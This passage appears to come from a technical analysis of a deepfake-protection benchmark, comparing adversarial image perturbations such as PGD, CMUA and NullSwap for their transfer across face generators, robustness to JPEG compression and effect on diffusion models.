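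A less robust method can also leave more damage after processing because it caused more to begin with. On StyleCLIP, JPEG at quality 90 reduces PGD's error by about 90%, to 0.512, which is still higher than DF-RAP's 0.381 and the 0.288 for the method of Ruiz and colleagues. The conference slides for *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation* recommend reporting robustness alongside disruption. Giving the absolute error after each kind of processing does both.

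### Transfer to other generators

Perturbations computed for one generator usually have little effect on another. The table compares PGD perturbations computed directly on each target with those computed on DiffAE or SimSwap. The last column shows CMUA, the universal pattern of Huang, Wang and colleagues, which Baek and colleagues computed on DiffAE and SimSwap together. All values are pixel errors.

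| Target | PGD on the target itself | PGD on DiffAE | PGD on SimSwap | CMUA on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 1.3715 | 0.0496 | 0.0515 | 0.0562 |
| StyleCLIP | 5.4086 | 0.0037 | 0.0061 | 0.0122 |
| pSp-mix | 0.5427 | 0.0019 | 0.0035 | 0.0062 |
| BlendFace | 0.0591 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

The transferred PGD perturbations cause at most 4% of the error that PGD causes when the owner knows the generator. *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation* describes this as overfitting, meaning the perturbation exploits the gradients of one generator.

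The benchmark's summary figure, transfer efficiency, is much less alarming. It divides the damage from a transferred perturbation by the damage from one computed on the target, then averages over generators and measures. PGD scores 0.45 for DiffAE and 0.47 for SimSwap. Like the robustness ratio, transfer efficiency includes BRISQUE, which doesn't fall to zero when the perturbation fails. It also includes targets such as DiffSwap, where even a perturbation computed on the target does almost nothing, so the ratio is close to 1.

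CMUA increases the error on every unseen generator. On StyleCLIP and pSp-mix, it causes more than three times the error of PGD computed on DiffAE. Only StarGAN's error exceeds 0.05, though, and it was already at about that level. CMUA is much weaker than PGD on the generators used in the calculation, with 82% lower error on DiffAE and 74% lower error on SimSwap. Baek and colleagues call this a slight degradation. Part of this loss may come from using one pattern for every photo, not from combining generators.

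LEAT, which combines generators but targets their internal features, loses only 2% and 7% compared with Latent Attack on the same two generators. Its results on unseen generators are hard to interpret because seven of the eight published values are identical to CMUA's, probably through a copying error.

### Diffusion models

*FaceShield*, a 2025 paper on a protection method for diffusion models, criticises earlier protection for working only against particular GANs. The benchmark supports this criticism for perturbations that maximise pixel error, because PGD, DF-RAP and the method of Ruiz and colleagues have almost no effect on DiffSwap and DiffFace.

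To find out why, Baek and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps in DiffAE and measured the effect of PGD:

| Denoising steps | Pixel error | LPIPS | CIDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.146 |
| 20 | 0.038 | 0.399 | 0.063 |
| 50 | 0.022 | 0.323 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.302 | 0.049 |
| 200 | 0.019 | 0.279 | 0.041 |

They conclude that repeated denoising gradually weakens the perturbation. Pixel error falls by 84% between 10 and 200 steps, but LPIPS falls by only 32%, so the edits may still look clearly wrong. Most of the drop in pixel error occurs between 10 and 20 steps, so the perturbation doesn't seem to weaken by a constant amount at each step.

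Part of the decline could come from computing the perturbation with one number of steps and testing it with another. The main result for PGD on DiffAE, 0.119, is close to the value for 10 steps. If Baek and colleagues computed the perturbation once with 10 steps and then changed only the editor's setting, poor transfer between settings would explain part of the decline. Recomputing the perturbation for each number of steps would separate this from the effect of denoising.

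Perturbations that target identity do work on some diffusion models. On DiffFace, Latent Attack reaches a CIDR of 0.691 and NullSwap 0.563, compared with 0.036 for PGD. This is probably because these models use features of the source photo to guide the whole denoising process, so an error in those features affects every step. JPEG compression at quality 70 reduces Latent Attack's CIDR on DiffFace to 0.088, while NullSwap's barely changes, at 0.566.
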